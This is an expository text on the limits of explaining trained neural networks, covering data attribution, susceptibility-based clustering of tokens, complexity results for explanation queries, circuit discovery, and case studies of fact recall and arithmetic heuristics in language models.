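In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) also ask how a particular model would have turned out with different data. This is more precise than the question in earlier work, which was how a new model with new random choices would have turned out. The difference matters because the effect of the data on a weight depends on where training starts. In the two-weight model, raising the target from 1 to 1.1 increases the final *w*₁ by 0.02 when training starts at 1.5 and 0, but by 0.05 when it starts at 0.5 and 0.

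MAGIC predicts how removing training examples would change a model's error. Researchers tested it on Gemma-2B, a language model, as it was trained to follow instructions. They removed random sets of 1% of the training examples, retrained the model and measured its error on test examples. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, while existing methods did no better than random guessing.

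This is the best evidence that a record of training can support an explanation. *GUILD* uses REPLAY for the same kind of calculation, reconstructing intermediate versions of the model as needed. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this takes an amount of computation comparable to training the model. A single calculation predicts how removing any set of examples would affect one output, so each output we want to explain needs a separate calculation. In principle, the output could be a single weight, and the result would be a list of how much each example had raised or lowered it.

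The prediction assumes, however, that the effects of removing examples add up, which is reasonable for 1% of the data but may not be for half of it. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applied such calculations to models with up to 2 billion weights, but had to modify the training procedures so that small changes in the setup had predictable effects. A list of a million small influences on one weight would be as hard to understand as the weight itself, unless the influential examples had something in common.

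### Watching structure form

Researchers can also study how larger structures form during training, rather than asking about single examples. Nanda and colleagues did this when they identified three phases in the training of a model on modular addition. Developmental interpretability is an attempt to build a general theory of this process, treating training as a series of sudden changes that depend on how the error varies near the current weights.

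One of its tools is the susceptibility, which Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, estimated for individual tokens in a small language model. They made many small changes to the model's weights and compared the error on one token in its context with the model's average error. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance, across these changes, between the rise in the average error and the amount by which the token's error exceeds the average.

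For example, suppose three variations raise the average error by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the token's error is 0, 0.2 and 0.4 above the average. The covariance is 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013. If the token's error had been 0.2 above the average each time, the susceptibility would have been 0. When tokens have similar susceptibilities, their errors respond similarly to changes in the weights, which suggests that the model uses the same internal structure to predict them.

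*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calculated sets of susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. The tokens formed clusters, such as words that start sentences, punctuation that ends them, mathematical notation and code. The paper concludes that the model has learned to respond to hundreds of patterns in its training data, and reports that this structure persists in larger models.

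These clusters connect the weights to patterns in the data without anyone choosing a circuit first. But on their own they describe a model at one moment. To find out when a structure formed, researchers have to repeat the measurement on earlier versions of the model. To show that a pattern in the data caused it, they have to train a model on data without that pattern.

### Laws for many weights at once

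*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes giving up on explaining individual weights in large models, calling tracking them "all but hopeless". It compares a future theory to the gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules.

Some laws of this kind exist for weights. According to one, a trained network's first layer responds most strongly to the combinations of inputs that most affect the network's output. If *W* is the table of first-layer weights, then *W*ᵀ*W* is roughly proportional to the average of *gg*ᵀ, where *g* lists how much the output changes with each input. In the delivery example, if one extra kilometre usually changed a network's output by 5 minutes and one extra parcel by 3, the squared weights for distance would add up to about 25/9, or 2.8, times those for parcels. The law is inexact, but it often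 predicts the most important directions in the first layer very accurately. Researchers have only partly explained why it holds.

The paper also answers the objection that the systems that theorists understand are primitive compared with large language models. It concedes that a theory of language models will take a long time, but argues that partial theories are already useful, for example in choosing a large model's learning rate from experiments on small ones. It lists finding a solvable model of deep, non-linear learning as an open problem, and says that nobody has yet found a general framework for one.

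## Are some trained models too complicated for any human explanation?

Some researchers think people can expect to understand only how a large network learned. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the code that trains a network is short, but the resulting weights may not compress into anything a person could hold in mind. They therefore recommend studying a network's task, its design and the rule that updates its weights, and they advise neuroscientists to study brains the same way.

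### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Lillicrap and Kording's main example is a comparison of tic-tac-toe and Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short set of rules for unbeatable play in Go. They think it would take so many rules that we can't know the number, and that any short list would leave out others that still matter a lot. If they are right, a network that plays Go well has to be complicated because the game itself is complicated.

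Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of networks that deal with the everyday world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from each other, so a network that represents them has to store each one. They also report that researchers could not readily compress photograph-classifying networks below about 100,000 weights, and that people couldn't understand the compressed versions either.

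This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a short description, but it doesn't show that none exists. The number of possible games proves little, as tic-tac-toe illustrates. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Ten piles of up to 999 counters have 10³⁰ possible positions, yet one rule is enough to play perfectly. The player writes the pile sizes in binary, one below the other, and tries to leave an even number of 1s in every column. Someone who didn't know this rule could study winning positions for years and conclude that they had no pattern. Similarly, the weights of the modular addition network would look like noise to anyone who didn't think of waves.

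Whether a model is too complicated to explain also depends on what counts as a description. AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, learned Go entirely by playing against itself, so its training code, the rules of Go and the random seed are in principle a short and complete description of its weights. But somebody would have to repeat the whole training to get even one move from this description. People don't have a short description that they could use to predict the moves without repeating the training.

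Lillicrap and Kording accept that their conclusion is provisional. They write that researchers may one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. They suggest that if understanding is impossible, researchers should look for a proof that it is.

### Which questions are hard for which models

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves results about a related problem. It compares kinds of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions, in a setting where every input and output is yes or no.

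Suppose a linear classifier gives a delivery 4 points for a long distance, 3 for rain, 2 for rush hour and 1 for many parcels, and predicts "late" if the total is at least 5. A long delivery in the rain with many parcels, outside rush hour, has 8 points. We can ask three questions about it:

- **What is the smallest change that flips the decision?** Changing one input is enough, because the total drops to 4 if the distance is short.
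- **What is the smallest sufficient reason?** The long distance and the rain guarantee "late" whatever the other inputs are, because they add up to 7. No single input is enough.
- **How many completions lead to "late"?** If we know only that the distance is long, 7 of the 8 combinations of the other inputs do, because any one of them brings the total to at least 5.

We can try all 16 combinations of four inputs, but 100 inputs have over 10³⁰ combinations, so we need a shortcut. For a linear classifier, we can answer the first two questions if we rank the inputs by how much they contribute to the decision and start at the top. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for counting completions exactly when the weights can be any size.

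For a tree, it is easy to count the input combinations that lead to a "late" prediction, because we can add up those that reach each "late" leaf. To find the smallest change that would alter the prediction, we look at every leaf with a different prediction and count how many of its conditions the delivery violates. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a single tree. Izza and colleagues dropped conditions from a path one at a time, which gives a reason from which no condition can be removed, but a different set of inputs may give a shorter reason.

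Barceló and colleagues proved their results for decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can merge again:

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear classifier | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the decision | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given reason sufficient? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
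| Number of completions | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Easy" means that some method can solve the problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists for the other entries, although nobody has proved it. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is easy to check but apparently hard to find. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check. A #P-complete problem requires counting all the solutions, and for a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution is hard.

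Networks are hard to analyze because their units can act as logic gates. A unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and a unit with a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A network can therefore encode any logic puzzle, and a question about the network can be as hard as the puzzle.

The table supports the common view that networks are the hardest to explain, but trees are not the easiest for every question. The comparison changes again if an explanation must hold for every possible case. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that finding the smallest set of inputs that always determines the output is easy for decision diagrams, while even checking whether a given set does so is hard for linear classifiers. In the delivery example, we can ignore the number of parcels only if no combination of the other inputs adds up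 to exactly 4. With many inputs and large weights, we may have to search a huge number of combinations to be sure that none does.

### What the worst case tells us about one model

These results are about whole classes of models. If the standard assumptions of complexity theory hold, no fast method can find the smallest input change that flips the decision for every network, but a particular network may still be simple. For example, if all the weights leading to its output are zero, it gives the same answer for every input, so no change can flip the decision.

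An easy entry in the table doesn't mean people can understand the model, either. A computer can quickly count completions for a tree with a million leaves, but nobody could read the tree. Barceló and colleagues point out that their questions concern single decisions and that the comparison depends on which questions one chooses, and they don't claim to have found the definitive measure of interpretability. None of the questions is about the steps of the computation.

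An approximate answer may also be enough. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can estimate the number of completions for every network to within a chosen percentage of the true number. Yet if we run a network on 10,000 random completions, we can usually estimate the share that leads to "late" to within one percentage point. Both results hold because an error of one percentage point is large relative to a tiny share. If one completion in a billion leads to "late", the sample will almost certainly contain none. Missing such rare cases hardly matters for planning deliveries, but it could matter when looking for a backdoor, whose trigger may be just as rare.

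### When simple models vote

Complexity results can also show what makes a model hard to explain. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied ensembles, such as random forests, which combine the votes of several models.

Two linear classifiers are enough to make most of these questions hard. Suppose both use the same weights, but one votes "yes" if the total is at least 1,000 and the other votes "yes" if it is at most 1,000. If the ensemble requires both votes, it outputs "yes" only when the total is exactly 1,000. Finding out whether any input gets a "yes" then requires finding out whether some of the weights add up to exactly 1,000, which is an NP-complete problem.

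A small number of trees is easier to analyze. We can pick one leaf from each tree, check whether their conditions are compatible and add up the votes. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have a billion such combinations, which a computer can go through. Five hundred trees with four leaves each have fewer leaves in total but about 10³⁰¹ combinations. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones if explanations matter. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is still hard with few trees, because it is already hard for one.

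Ensembles of trees remain hard to explain in general, even if every tree has a small fixed size. An explainable boosting machine without terms for pairs of inputs avoids some of this difficulty because each of its small trees uses only one input. To check whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason for its prediction, we can set each remaining input to the least favourable point on its curve and add up the values from all the curves.

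### The smallest circuit

Researchers who look for circuits face similar limits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes several versions of the task for multilayer networks. One version asks whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size, such as 20 units, that still produces the network's output for one particular input when everything else is removed. This problem is NP-complete, and it becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to work for every possible input. Limiting the network to a few layers doesn't make the task easy, and under standard assumptions no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

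Adolfi and colleagues suggest a more modest goal, a circuit that contains at least one unit it can't do without. To find one, we can list the network's units and remove them in that order. If the output is right at the start and wrong when no units are left, some removal must change it from right to wrong. The units left just before that removal form the circuit. In a network with 1,000 units, we can find such a removal in about 10 runs by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. But the circuit may have 900 units, and we would know only that one of them is necessary.

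They argue that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time whenever doing so hardly changes the behaviour, is well suited to finding circuits of this kind. This would explain why the circuits it finds often contain unnecessary parts and fail on other inputs.

Adolfi and colleagues write that the results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. For instance, researchers can translate the search for a circuit that works on one input into a standard logic problem, for which good software exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Adolfi and colleagues are less hopeful that trained networks happen to have a structure that makes the hard problems easy. They say the evidence so far is against it, but much of this evidence comes from the failures of current methods, so better methods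 could change that conclusion.

### Fifteen hundred athletes

Even unlimited computing power can't find a simple rule where there isn't one. Researchers at Google DeepMind may have run into this problem when they studied how a language model recalls facts. In *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), they gave Pythia-2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", using the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

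The general route was fairly clear and mostly matched the one described in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). Early attention layers combine the first and last names, and several layers of units turn the result into activations from which a linear probe can read the sport. Later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

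The researchers couldn't work out how the layers of units look up the sport. One hypothesis was that the first few of these layers give every full name its own arbitrary code and the later ones look up the sport for each code. If so, a probe that tries to predict the sport from the activations in between should do no better than guessing. But the probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer, which refuted the strict version of the hypothesis. After six to seven months of full-time work, the team had essentially given up.

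They don't find this very surprising in hindsight. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett played baseball. A network with one unit for each athlete would be easy to read, but it would waste units, and there is no reason to expect gradient descent to produce one.

If the three sports were equally common and names gave no hint of the sport, recording the sports of 1,500 athletes would take about 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes. Almost no list of this kind has a much shorter description, because there are far more possible lists than short descriptions. Real names give some hints, such as by suggesting where an athlete's family comes from, but not enough to replace the list. So Lillicrap and Kording's step from "nobody has found a short description" to "none exists" is reasonable in this case.

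The list is still a correct explanation of what this part of the model does, and anyone can read it and test it one name at a time. Each entry is presumably there because the training text linked that athlete to that sport. Nobody can yet explain how the weights store the list.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Arithmetic has a short general method, but language models don't necessarily learn it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four language models with no special training in arithmetic. Their main example is Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, and one of their prompts is "226 − 68 =".

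The researchers first found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96. In each of the middle and later layers, about 200 units, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to get the right answers. Many of these units follow a simple rule of thumb. One activates for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range.

Each rule is too vague to give the answer, but several together can identify it. Suppose a second unit raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises those from 140 to 160. Only 158, the correct answer, gets a higher score from all three units. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 in a similar way, by combining an estimate of the sum with the sum's last digit.

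Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation as following at least one rule of thumb. The criterion was fairly loose, because a unit could qualify if the calculations that activated it overlapped by just over 60% with those the rule covered. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers, and that these rules were the main source of correct answers from early in training.

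People can describe this mechanism, but it has no compact logic like the circles in modular addition. A researcher can check what one unit does and predict which calculations will become less accurate without it. To predict all of the model's mistakes, they would need to know how thousands of small effects add up.

### Explaining less than everything

Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the layers that look up facts as a table and studying how the rest of the model uses its entries. A person can explain how to use a phone book without knowing any of the numbers in it. Similarly, researchers who know which direction in the activations represents basketball can predict the effect of replacing it with the direction for baseball, even for an athlete they have never heard of. Still, the team considers its failure to decode the table evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering a whole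 model.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that such coarser descriptions can explain much. They think the comparison with a gas fails because atoms are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and shaped by everything the animal has experienced. They also argue that a compact description of a system that deals with a complicated world can't do the system's job. This is convincing, but an explanation doesn't have to do the model's job. Lillicrap and Kording accept, for example, that a simplified account of how people move their eyes could help predict the movements.

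Understanding a small part of a model is enough for some purposes. For example, someone who wants to know whether a medical model treats asthma as protective may need to examine only one of its terms.

Another option is to train simpler models, such as the language models with mostly zero weights. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an online essay, argues that this can't help much because people write about everything, so any model that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would be hard to understand. According to the essay, the complexity comes from the subject matter, not the tables of weights. One commenter replied that if people could fully interpret a network, they could rewrite it as ordinary code, so a readable version must be possible. The essay's author answered that such a version might exist without anyone being able to find it directly.

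Simpler training can make a model's steps easier to understand, but it can't reduce arbitrary facts to a rule. Designers could move some of those facts into an ordinary database that the model queries. The list of facts would be just as long, but people could read and correct each entry.
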